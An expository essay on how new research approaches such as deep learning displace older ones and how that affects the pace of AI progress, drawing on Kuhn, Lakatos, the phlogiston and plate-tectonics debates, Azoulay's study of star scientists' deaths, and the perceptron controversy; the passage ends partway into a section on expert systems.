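# How new approaches displace older research programmes, and what this does to the pace of progress in AI

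## What it means for one approach to displace another

In science and engineering, a new approach to a problem displaces an older one when its success draws away researchers, money and attention. This has happened several times in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers moved from hand-written rules to statistical learning, and later from most other statistical methods to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Each time, the new methods improved quickly, and much of the earlier work slowed or stopped.

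Researchers who move to a new approach stop improving the old one, and the improvements they would have made are lost. The net rate of progress takes into account both this loss and the new approach's gains. It is how fast the frontier (the best performance that any approach reaches at a given time) moves as a result. How much the lost improvements matter depends partly on arithmetic, which is simple but easy to get wrong, and partly on how research communities change their minds, which historians and philosophers of science were studying long before AI became a large field.

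### Paradigms and research programmes

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used the word paradigm for an achievement that a whole community recognises and that for a time supplies it with model problems and solutions. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Students learn their field from such examples, so they seldom disagree about fundamentals when they become researchers. Kuhn also used the word more loosely, for the methods, standard examples and standards of success that a research community shares at a given time, and this sense is more useful for AI. He called work within a paradigm normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to doing a crossword, where the solver has a reasonable chance of success and already knows what sort of thing a solution is. Kuhn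 thought this narrow focus made research more efficient. Once researchers studying electricity agreed on Franklin's theory, for example, they stopped restating first principles and built special equipment to study a few selected phenomena. Puzzles that researchers expect to solve but can't are called anomalies, and enough of them can shake confidence in the methods themselves. A rival paradigm may then take over.

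The philosopher Imre Lakatos used "research programme" to mean a succession of theories that share a hard core. When a prediction fails, the programme's followers keep the core and revise the auxiliary assumptions around it, which Lakatos called the protective belt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernican astronomy, which implied that nearer stars should shift against farther ones as the Earth moves. Nobody detected a shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but astronomers had not abandoned the core. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme that no longer does this is degenerating, though it may still recover. Outside philosophy, "research programme" usually means a line of work that many people pursue over years,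 based on a common core idea.

Kuhn thought it rare for two paradigms to coexist peacefully in a mature science, whereas Lakatos judged each programme against its rivals. Machine learning has resembled both pictures at different times. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the 1990s and 2000s as a period when several families of model were reasonably competitive in accuracy. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose sharply and the other families stagnated.

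### Where AI does not fit

Both men had natural science in mind. Kuhn distinguished the sciences from medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need, and AI is at least partly a technology. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, regarded it as a science of design whose goal was to make intelligent machines. The AI researcher François Chollet said "We're doing engineering" when Koch and Peterson interviewed him.

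Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, worked out how far the analogy goes. Their unit of analysis is the model type, such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines (which separate classes of data by the widest possible margin). Researchers commit to a model type much as Kuhn's scientists commit to a paradigm, and try to extend it to new problems. When it fails, they act like Lakatos's scientists and adjust the settings or attribute the failure to too little data or computing power. But a model type is not a theory and does not straightforwardly consist of hypotheses. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, likewise writes that modern AI has advanced largely by repeated changes aimed at better performance, without the theoretical understanding that usually comes before reliable technology.

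AI relies on benchmarks for much of what other fields get from theory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a data set with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare two approaches that have no theory in common, which makes it easier to persuade people to switch. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled "a lot of stigma" around deep learning, which began to lift only with striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood.

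However, Dotan and Milli argue that this benchmark, a very large collection of labelled pictures called ImageNet, favoured neural networks by accustoming researchers to comparing methods where data and computing power are plentiful. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks and large networks depend on each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and large networks are so opaque that reviewers find it hard to judge them by anything other than benchmark results.

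### Channels of displacement

One approach displaces another through people's decisions about money, jobs, publication, teaching and equipment; a better score alone is not enough. People can keep making those decisions in an approach's favour long after anyone last checked how it compares technically with the alternatives.

In AI, the funders changed along with the methods. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies have their own reasons to stay with what works. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* names two economic processes that may reinforce each other in reducing diversity: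 economies of scale and scope, and collective choice problems.

Hiring works more slowly, because people need time to acquire new expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who try to change discipline face a penalty in admissions, even before they have a professional reputation to lose. Having a referee who publishes in the target discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Those who did enrol were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Changing discipline is a bigger move than changing machine-learning method, so the effect may not be the same size within AI. But the result suggests that early-career researchers, as well as ageing professors, lose output while they learn a new approach and their old expertise loses value.

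Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences. Koch and Peterson trace how a best-in-field benchmark score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major ones. An author who needs such a score does best to make a small change to the current leading method. A rising community can also found its own venue. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes how deep learning researchers did this in 2013 with the International Conference on Learning Representations. The pressure to score well on benchmarks persists, and *Position* (2026) criticises the field for judging work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings.

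What students are taught affects which approaches the next generation of researchers finds easy to use. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog until the mid-1990s, and that for most of that time their students had to master one or both. These languages suited the logical expressions of rule-based AI and made neural networks cumbersome to write, so requiring students to learn them also favoured the rule-based approach.

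Displacement is hardest to reverse when it happens through tools and hardware. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" to describe an idea succeeding because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. She reports that a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and was profitable only if it stayed in use for more than three years, so designers optimised for operations they could be sure of. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators built for standard networks. Dotan and Milli describe a feedback loop in software, in which the growing popularity of deep learning led large companies to write free packages that made it easier to use, which made it more popular. Whether this slows progress is less clear than Hooker's title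 implies. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating effort on what the machines already do well can also speed progress up.

### What becomes of the old approach

One of four things can happen to the old approach: it dies out, is absorbed into the new one, survives in a niche, or goes dormant. Which of these happens often matters more for the next replacement than for the current one.

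An approach is extinct when nobody works on it any more and the skills it required have been lost with the people who had them. Kuhn wrote that when a new synthesis attracts most of the next generation, the older schools gradually disappear, partly because their members convert and partly because the profession ignores those who don't. The Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent in the middle of the eighteenth century, lived to be nearly the last of his school. In AI, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other statistical methods have lost ground but are not extinct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the finding that they "rapidly faded away" around 2014, but the underlying data, publication rates from 1993 to 2018, show stagnation. Koch and Peterson reasonably treat this as a decline in relevance, since the field as a whole was growing exponentially,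 but researchers were still publishing a steady number of papers on these methods. Koch and Peterson add that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older tools.

An older method can survive in a niche. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of variables, remains well established in medicine, according to *From inference to prediction* (2026), although the use of such techniques has grown more slowly than the output of the fields that use them. Survival in a niche can mislead anyone who measures progress, because if people stop using an old method on the tasks where it does badly, its average performance rises even though the method hasn't improved.

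Absorption is an outcome in which the new approach incorporates parts of the old one, or the reverse. The surviving part may be a technique or only a problem to solve. Other model types were often better than neural networks at causal, logical or probabilistic reasoning, and Dotan and Milli noted that researchers were trying to give neural networks these abilities. Conversely, engineers who stay with an older technology can extend its life by borrowing components developed for its rival.

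A dormant approach is one that has been nearly abandoned but could be revived, and neural networks are the standard example. Hooker writes that most of the algorithms they needed were in place some three decades before the field widely accepted neural networks. A small group kept working on them in the meantime. In her account, Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer had no such group to continue them after he died in 1871, so twentieth-century engineers had to rediscover the stored program and conditional branching. Researchers can resume a dormant approach where it stopped but have to reinvent an extinct one, and an observer at the time may not be able to tell which kind he is looking at.

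### The arithmetic of the frontier

Suppose that a single test scores an old approach at 60 and a new one at 40. The old one gains 2 points a year and the new one gains 8. Anyone who wants the best performance uses whichever is better at the time, so the frontier is the maximum of the two scores and not their sum. After *t* years:

frontier = max(60 + 2*t*, 40 + 8*t*)

The new approach closes a gap of 20 points at 6 points a year. It therefore reaches the crossing point, where it first performs as well as the old one, after 20/6 ≈ 3.3 years, at a score of 66.7. The frontier rises by 2 points a year until then and by 8 afterwards. It never rises by 10, the two groups' combined annual improvement, because it is always the score of the better approach alone. If everyone still working on the old approach resigned in year 4, the frontier would still rise by 8 points a year.

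The frontier's slope changes when a new approach overtakes an old one, but its level doesn't jump, because the two approaches score the same at that moment. Real records often do show a jump, and one reason is that nobody entered the new method in the test until it was well ahead. The 2012 ImageNet contest is an example. Dotan and Milli note that the 2010 and 2011 contests had no deep learning entries.

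Suppose some researchers switch to the new approach before it is ahead, so that the old one gains only 1 point a year and the new one gains 10.

| Year | Old | New | Frontier | Old, early move | New, early move | Frontier, early move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 62 | 48 | 62 | 61 | 50 | 61 |
| 2 | 64 | 56 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| 3 | 66 | 64 | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
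| 4 | 68 | 72 | 72 | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 90 | 90 |

Until year 2.5, the frontier is lower than it would have been without the move, by up to 2.2 points, but in year 5 it is at 90 instead of 80. If the people who switch need retraining and contribute nothing in their first year, the break-even comes at 2.75 years and the score in year 5 is 88. The switch still leaves the frontier higher by year 5, but researchers who move early can't know that it will, because they haven't yet seen how fast the new approach will improve. If it had gained only 4 points a year even with the extra people, the frontier would have stayed for ten years below the level the old approach would have reached had nobody left.

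The usual picture of a technology's life is the consultant Richard Foster's S-curve. As a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes it, performance improves slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears a limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships. The lecture adds that the curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". Its horizontal axis is effort, not time. When researchers leave an approach, effort falls, and performance levels off over time whether or not the approach had room to improve. A plateau that begins after people have left is therefore weak evidence that the approach had reached its limit.

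Suppose the new approach in the original example levels off at 85, which it reaches after 5.6 years. If nobody is working on the old approach by then, further progress depends on a third. If a small group has been improving a third approach from 30 points at 5 points a year, it reaches 85 in year 11, after a standstill of a little over five years. If that group had disbanded at the start and others had to begin again from 30 when the plateau came, the standstill would last eleven years. The ceiling also reduces the benefit of moving early. Moving early brings the frontier to 85 in year 4.5 instead of year 5.6, which is a lead of about thirteen months rather than a lasting 10 points.

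The sum matters only if the approaches can be combined. If half of every later gain on the old approach carries over into a system that uses both, the frontier rises by 9 points a year after the crossing point, and abandoning the old approach slows that rise by 1 point a year. The frontier would rise by 10 points a year only if every gain carried over in full.

All of this assumes that approaches are compared on a single scale. Dotan and Milli describe two models, one better with little data and the other better with a lot. Which model is better then depends on the amount of data, and the new approach may never overtake the old one where data are scarce. Any single date for when it did so therefore depends on the test used.

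### What to look for in each case

The effect of a replacement on the pace of progress depends on four quantities: the change of slope, the disruption from retraining, the knowledge lost, and the effect on the next replacement. The change of slope is the frontier's speed after the crossing point minus its speed before. In the example, this difference is 6 points a year. Calculating it requires results for both approaches on the same test, with the old approach measured while people were still working on it. Disruption from retraining appears as a dip or delay in the output of researchers who switched, and in the number who left the field instead.

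The knowledge lost is harder to count, because neither benchmark scores nor the frontier arithmetic measures it. Philosophers use the term Kuhn-loss for cases where a later science can no longer explain something that an earlier one explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn expected a new theory to keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, but allowed that it might lose some explanatory power. Machine learning offers a modest parallel. Koch and Peterson observe that papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

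How one replacement affects the next depends on which other approaches still have people, tools and a record of what they tried when the dominant approach levels off. Nobody can observe this yet for a recent replacement, so the evidence has to come from older ones that have already been followed by another.

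## Chemistry, geology and biomedicine: how older sciences changed over

Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen in the late eighteenth century, and geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move. Enough time has passed for historians to study who switched and when, and, in chemistry, what happened when the oxygen theory ran into trouble. In biomedicine, which has had no comparable upheaval in recent decades, economists have measured what happens to a small field when its most prominent scientist dies.

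### Phlogiston and oxygen

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) supposed that metals and everything combustible contain a substance, phlogiston, which escapes when things burn. When a metal rusts or is heated in air, it turns into a residue that chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. Stahl thought the metal became a calx by losing phlogiston, and would turn back into metal if it regained some. *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory* (Vihalemm, 2000) describes how metal was recovered from a calx by adding charcoal, oil, resin or fat, all supposedly rich in phlogiston, to the melting pot. The English chemist Joseph Priestley thought that burning in a closed vessel often stops early because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. Philip Ball writes in *Chemistry World* that phlogiston also explained acidity, respiration and chemical reactivity.

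A known difficulty for the theory was that metals gain weight when they turn into calx. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, recounts how Antoine Lavoisier learned of this in 1772 and began heating phosphorus and sulphur under an inverted glass. They became heavier and the volume of air shrank. At first he thought burning substances both absorb air and release phlogiston, but he later suggested leaving phlogiston out of the explanation. In 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that scored four to five times better than ordinary air on his test of air quality. He called it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and later named the gas oxygen, meaning "acid-former", because he believed all acids contain it.

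In 1783 Priestley still found support for phlogiston when he heated lead calx in "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he took to be phlogiston itself. The gas disappeared and the calx turned into lead, as he had predicted. Lavoisier found his answer in an experiment by Henry Cavendish, who had ignited a mixture of inflammable air and oxygen and obtained water. If water is a compound of the two gases, then in Priestley's vessel oxygen had left the calx and combined with the hydrogen, and the lead had absorbed nothing. *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* points out that Lavoisier attacked phlogiston openly only after this. In 1785 he passed steam over red-hot iron in front of an audience and weighed everything, to show that the weights of the two gases add up to the weight of the water. He gave the proportion of oxygen to eight decimal places. Many in the audience were impressed, but many phlogistonists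 doubted both the precision and the interpretation.

French chemists changed sides quickly. Kusch cites a count by the historian Carleton Perrin, in which 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, another 24 declared their support in the 1790s, and only 6 still resisted after 1789. In the German-speaking lands the argument came later and centred on Lavoisier's mercury experiment. Several phlogistonists claimed that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier had used old calx that had absorbed water. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin repeated the experiment with calx that his opponents had sent him, before more than a dozen witnesses, including some of his opponents' own students. The two sides had in effect agreed on this benchmark beforehand, and the resistance gave way within months.

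### What chemistry lost, and whether it mattered

Phlogiston theorists could explain why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do. They held that all metals contained phlogiston, which made them shiny and easy to hammer or draw into wire, and that the ores lacked it. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element, so he could not explain the resemblance by a common ingredient. This is the best-known example of Kuhn-loss. Kuhn thought that chemistry lost "some actual and much potential explanatory power" through Lavoisier's reform. Physicists had no replacement for this explanation until around 1900, when they began to attribute the common properties of metals to electrons that move freely through them.

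Vihalemm disputes that this was a true Kuhn-loss, arguing that explaining a property by a "principle" that carries it was a habit of older natural philosophy that chemistry was giving up anyway. Stahl's scientific achievement was to see that burning a metal and recovering it are the same process in opposite directions. Lavoisier kept that idea and made it quantitative. If Vihalemm is right, the new theory absorbed the most useful part of the old one. Many of the old theory's experimental results also survived, much as programs that predict protein structures later relied on structures that biologists had measured.

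The philosopher Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), thinks the loss was more serious, because Lavoisier's own theory was wrong in several places that his critics could already see. It attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, a weightless fluid that oxygen gas was supposed to release as it condensed. But gunpowder burns without any surrounding oxygen gas, since its oxygen is in solid form, and burning carbon gives off heat even though it produces a gas. Lavoisier also believed that hydrochloric acid contained oxygen, which better techniques would eventually extract, but it contains none. Some chemists therefore used both theories, explaining weights with oxygen and what we would now call energy with phlogiston.

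The philosopher Alan Musgrave defended the switch on Lakatos's terms, arguing that the phlogiston programme stopped making successful new predictions after 1783 while Lavoisier's continued to. Chang replies that Cavendish's version of phlogiston theory, published in 1784, made the same predictions. In that version, hydrogen is water with added phlogiston and oxygen is water deprived of it, so iron that gives up its phlogiston to water should rust and release hydrogen, as it does. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to make an acid, not water. Chang also lists 24 men of science who held on to phlogiston, stayed neutral or attacked Lavoisier on new grounds.

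In a later book, *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang concluded that chemists should have kept both systems. He argued that phlogiston would have led them sooner to the study of energy, and perhaps to electrical phenomena such as cathode rays and the photoelectric effect. On this view, abandoning phlogiston slowed net progress for much of the next century.

Kusch objects that there was no single phlogiston system to keep. Cavendish, Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan disagreed about what phlogiston was. Chang's link between phlogiston and electrons requires a weightless fluid, which conflicts with the view that phlogiston was a gas one could weigh. The Dutchman Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Kusch also thinks the list of dissenters is padded. Three of them were dead by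 1786, and one of the supposed neutrals, Claude-Louis Berthollet, was Lavoisier's closest ally. Most chemists could not check every experiment themselves and had to judge whose results to trust. Kusch thinks that by the 1790s they had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side, whatever the experiments alone could prove.

Van Marum's example is hard for Chang to answer because van Marum was the person best placed to turn phlogiston into a theory of electricity. But even if most chemists had good reason to switch, it doesn't follow that all of them should have. Oxygen chemistry would have lost very little if a handful of people had worked on heat and the acids that its theory explained poorly. Some chemists did stay with phlogiston, though they didn't offer much of an alternative. Priestley, the most famous of them, accepted the oxygen theory of acids in 1788, which was one of the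 parts of the new chemistry that turned out to be false.

The historian Robert Siegfried judged that experiments had refuted the central assumptions of Lavoisier's theory by about 1815. Perrin replied that the chemistry of 1815 grew out of Lavoisier's research without another dramatic upheaval. If Perrin is right, chemists corrected the theory's errors within the new programme and did not need to return to the old one.

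### Plate tectonics

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and the Americans were the most hostile. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* explains that few American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence was, so the theory addressed questions they were not studying. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that the theory had few followers left in the 1940s.

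The theory of continental drift revived because of new measurements. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s, researchers with a more sensitive magnetometer and a wider range of rock samples could use this to work out where the north pole had been in earlier ages. Then, in the early 1960s, oceanographers discovered magnetic reversals in sea-floor rocks, which according to EGU's *Plate Tectonics and Ocean Drilling* made drift sound plausible again. New crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards, and each strip preserves the direction of the field when it cooled. Since the field reverses from time to time, the strips record how the sea floor has moved.

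The physicist James Trefil writes that geologists then abandoned the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years. They accepted plate tectonics, which revived Wegener's theory of continental drift after decades of dormancy, keeping its central idea but replacing much of the rest. Wegener had believed, for instance, that the average height of the continents increases over time, which is false, and he had no good account of what moves them. Plate tectonics explained the movement by slow convection in the Earth's mantle.

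Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in these events, maintains in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that the theory had not yet been demonstrated when the community adopted it. Geologists weighed the observations that fitted the theory against a few major ones that seemed to contradict it, and put the latter aside until someone could explain them. Lavoisier's supporters had done much the same with hydrochloric acid. It really did count against their theory, but the two situations would have looked alike when scientists were switching.

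### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck, who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because it persuades those opponents. If he was right, how fast a science can change depends on how fast its members leave, and a better approach may have to wait decades for its full share of researchers.

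The speed of the change in geology makes this doubtful. If a research career lasts forty years, retirement and death replace about an eighth of a profession in five years. Most of the geologists who came to accept plate tectonics in Trefil's five years must have changed their minds. Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists tended to accept the theory sooner than younger ones. One possible reason is that a geologist with a secure post and an established reputation had less to lose by backing a theory that might fail.

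David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested Planck's claim on the reception of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They followed what a sample of scientists, 78 according to the journal *Hektoen International*, wrote about evolution from 1859 to 1869. Age explained little or none of the difference between those who accepted that species evolve and those who did not. The role of age is more disputed in chemistry. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann concluded in 1978 that age and nationality both affected which side chemists took, whereas Chang attributes the age effect only to the ordinary readiness of the young to try new things. Of the five people on Chang's list who attacked Lavoisier on new grounds, four were eighteen or younger when Lavoisier's textbook appeared in 1789.

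Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier tests found little support for the idea that established scientists are slow to accept paradigm-shifting ideas. But those tests mostly recorded opinions, and a scientist can accept a new theory without changing what they work on, as machine learning researchers who stayed active after 2012 but did not adapt may have done. Publications are the evidence needed to tell whether eminent people affect what a field works on.

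### When a leading scientist dies early

Azoulay and colleagues selected 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the relevant American workforce, for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. A long illness preceded 229 of the deaths, and 185 were sudden.

To decide which papers belonged to a dead scientist's field, the economists started with each paper from the scientist's last five years on which he or she was the last author, a position that in the life sciences normally belongs to the head of the laboratory. They then used a PubMed function that finds papers on the same subject by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords, without regard to who cites or works with whom. Each starting paper and its related papers made up one subfield. A 1998 paper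 on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 72 related papers. This procedure produced 3,076 small subfields that seldom overlap.

To find control subfields, the economists searched the same journals in the same years for papers whose last author was an elite scientist who was still alive. The living and dead scientists had to be within five years of each other in age, and their papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. This gave 31,142 control subfields belonging to 5,809 living scientists. The economists assigned each control subfield the date of death of the matched scientist, then compared the change after a real death with the change after the assigned date, a method called difference-in-differences. They needed this comparison because activity in both groups typically peaked about two years before the death and then declined, so an increase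 reported below often means a slower decline than in the controls.

Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Because former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, the total rose by about 5.2 per cent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 23 per cent for co-authors and rose by about 12 per cent for others. Both effects grew over the following years, and neither appeared before the death.

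The rise among people who had never worked with the star was steeper for papers that later attracted more citations:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1 per cent | +37.7% |

The first three figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. So, judging by citations, the extra papers that followed the death were useful to other scientists rather than minor work.

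Most of the new authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but brought different knowledge to them. The number of papers that cited no work from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that did cite such work hardly changed. The new papers also drew on more recent research.

#### What kept outsiders away

Few of the stars were in a position to block rivals through control of grants and journals. In the five years before they died, only 3 of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and another 3 were journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge such a prominent person. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, but by only about 4 per cent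 after the deaths of the rest, a rise that could be chance.

The star's colleagues may have deterred newcomers too. Among subfields of the more highly cited stars, entry was weaker where the papers closely resembled one another, where the authors formed a tight network, and where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels or received much of the funding. These comparisons are less secure than the main result. The differences between close-knit and looser subfields are not statistically significant, and the researchers present all of these patterns as correlations because the two kinds of subfield may have differed in other ways.

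The results partly support Planck, but they don't show that old scientists hold out against new ideas. Most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for older ones. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before their death.

#### Why a death is not a paradigm shift

When Lavoisier's system displaced phlogiston, chemists left the old approach because they had a rival theory to adopt. The death of a star scientist supplies no such theory, and it leaves the field's questions, journals and laboratories in place. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether later papers that cited the newcomers stopped citing the work that came before, which would suggest that the old work had become obsolete. They found no radical break. They suggest that scientists have a lot to lose by resisting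 a paradigm shift once it has begun, whereas in ordinary research no discovery is so plainly decisive, and eminent scientists can keep others out for longer. This could explain why they found an effect of eminence when the tests on Darwin and plate tectonics found hardly any effect of age. Planck's remark may therefore fit everyday science better than the revolutions he probably had in mind.

The findings may not apply to every field. Where research depends on expensive equipment, Azoulay and colleagues expect the people who already control it to take over from the star. Much of present-day AI fits that description better than a yeast laboratory does. They also note that the barriers may do some good, because a leader who keeps a young field together may help its members build on shared methods.

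The deaths did not increase the total amount of research either. The newcomers published no more papers overall, and won no more grants, than comparable scientists working near a star who had not died. Their extra papers in the deceased star's subfield at least partly replaced papers they would have written in other areas, and nobody knows how good those papers would have been.

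## Neural networks and symbolic AI: each displaced in turn

Neural networks attracted money and researchers in the late 1950s, lost most of both by 1970, recovered in the late 1980s, and lost ground again before deep learning made them dominant. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit rules and logical statements, replaced them after the first decline and later declined too. Because neural networks eventually worked so well, this history is an obvious place to look for progress lost by abandoning an approach too early.

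### The perceptron and its limits

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. To train it, an experimenter shows it examples and adjusts the weights after each wrong answer. If any set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, which had a "retina" of 400 input units, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs. Training changed only the weights between the intermediate units and the outputs.

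A unit with two inputs can compute "and" if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. It cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. XOR then requires that:

- with both inputs off, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*
- with only the first input on, the output is 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*
- with only the second input on, the output is 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*

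Therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, but XOR requires 0. Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With an output threshold of 0.5, a single active input gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it.

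Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd or even number of points on the retina are on. They showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, a perceptron needs some units connected to more and more points as the retina grows. These requirements defeated the purpose of a machine that was supposed to combine many small, local observations. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily.

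These proofs covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers, and they called checking this judgement an important problem. Neural network researchers already knew that hidden units would overcome the limits, but they had no good method of training them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

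### Why researchers left

Most of the people who could have answered *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book usually said to have ended research on neural networks, had left the field before it appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford switched to signal processing in the mid-1960s, where its learning method worked well for antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute abandoned neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and then built Shakey, a robot that used symbolic reasoning. Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks, but a former Navy official told Olazaran that he was failing to attract more money well before the book appeared. The Office of Naval Research could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident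 in 1971.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read the proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert wrote that the book misleadingly suggested one-layer networks were the heart of the neural network approach. He also admitted that he and Minsky wrote it partly because they thought neural networks were wasting funding and research effort.

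In his thesis, Olazaran went further, arguing that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it cannot explain the ending. That is hard to accept in this case. Nobody in the 1960s had an adequate way to train a network with hidden layers. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group ran into this problem before they left neural network research, so they had good reasons to try something else. But the lack of a training method was also a reason to look for one, and few people were looking after 1970.

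Neural network research declined but did not stop. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and others continued it, often in work closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI. Fukushima's work led to the convolutional networks that later dominated image recognition.

### Expert systems

Symbolic AI's main commercial product was the expert system. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, then applied them to each new case. Mycin covered blood diseases and Internist covered internal medicine. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* explains why such systems were hard to extend. Writing down the knowledge could take years or even decades, the rules handled uncertainty badly, and large systems became brittle and made errors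 of common sense.

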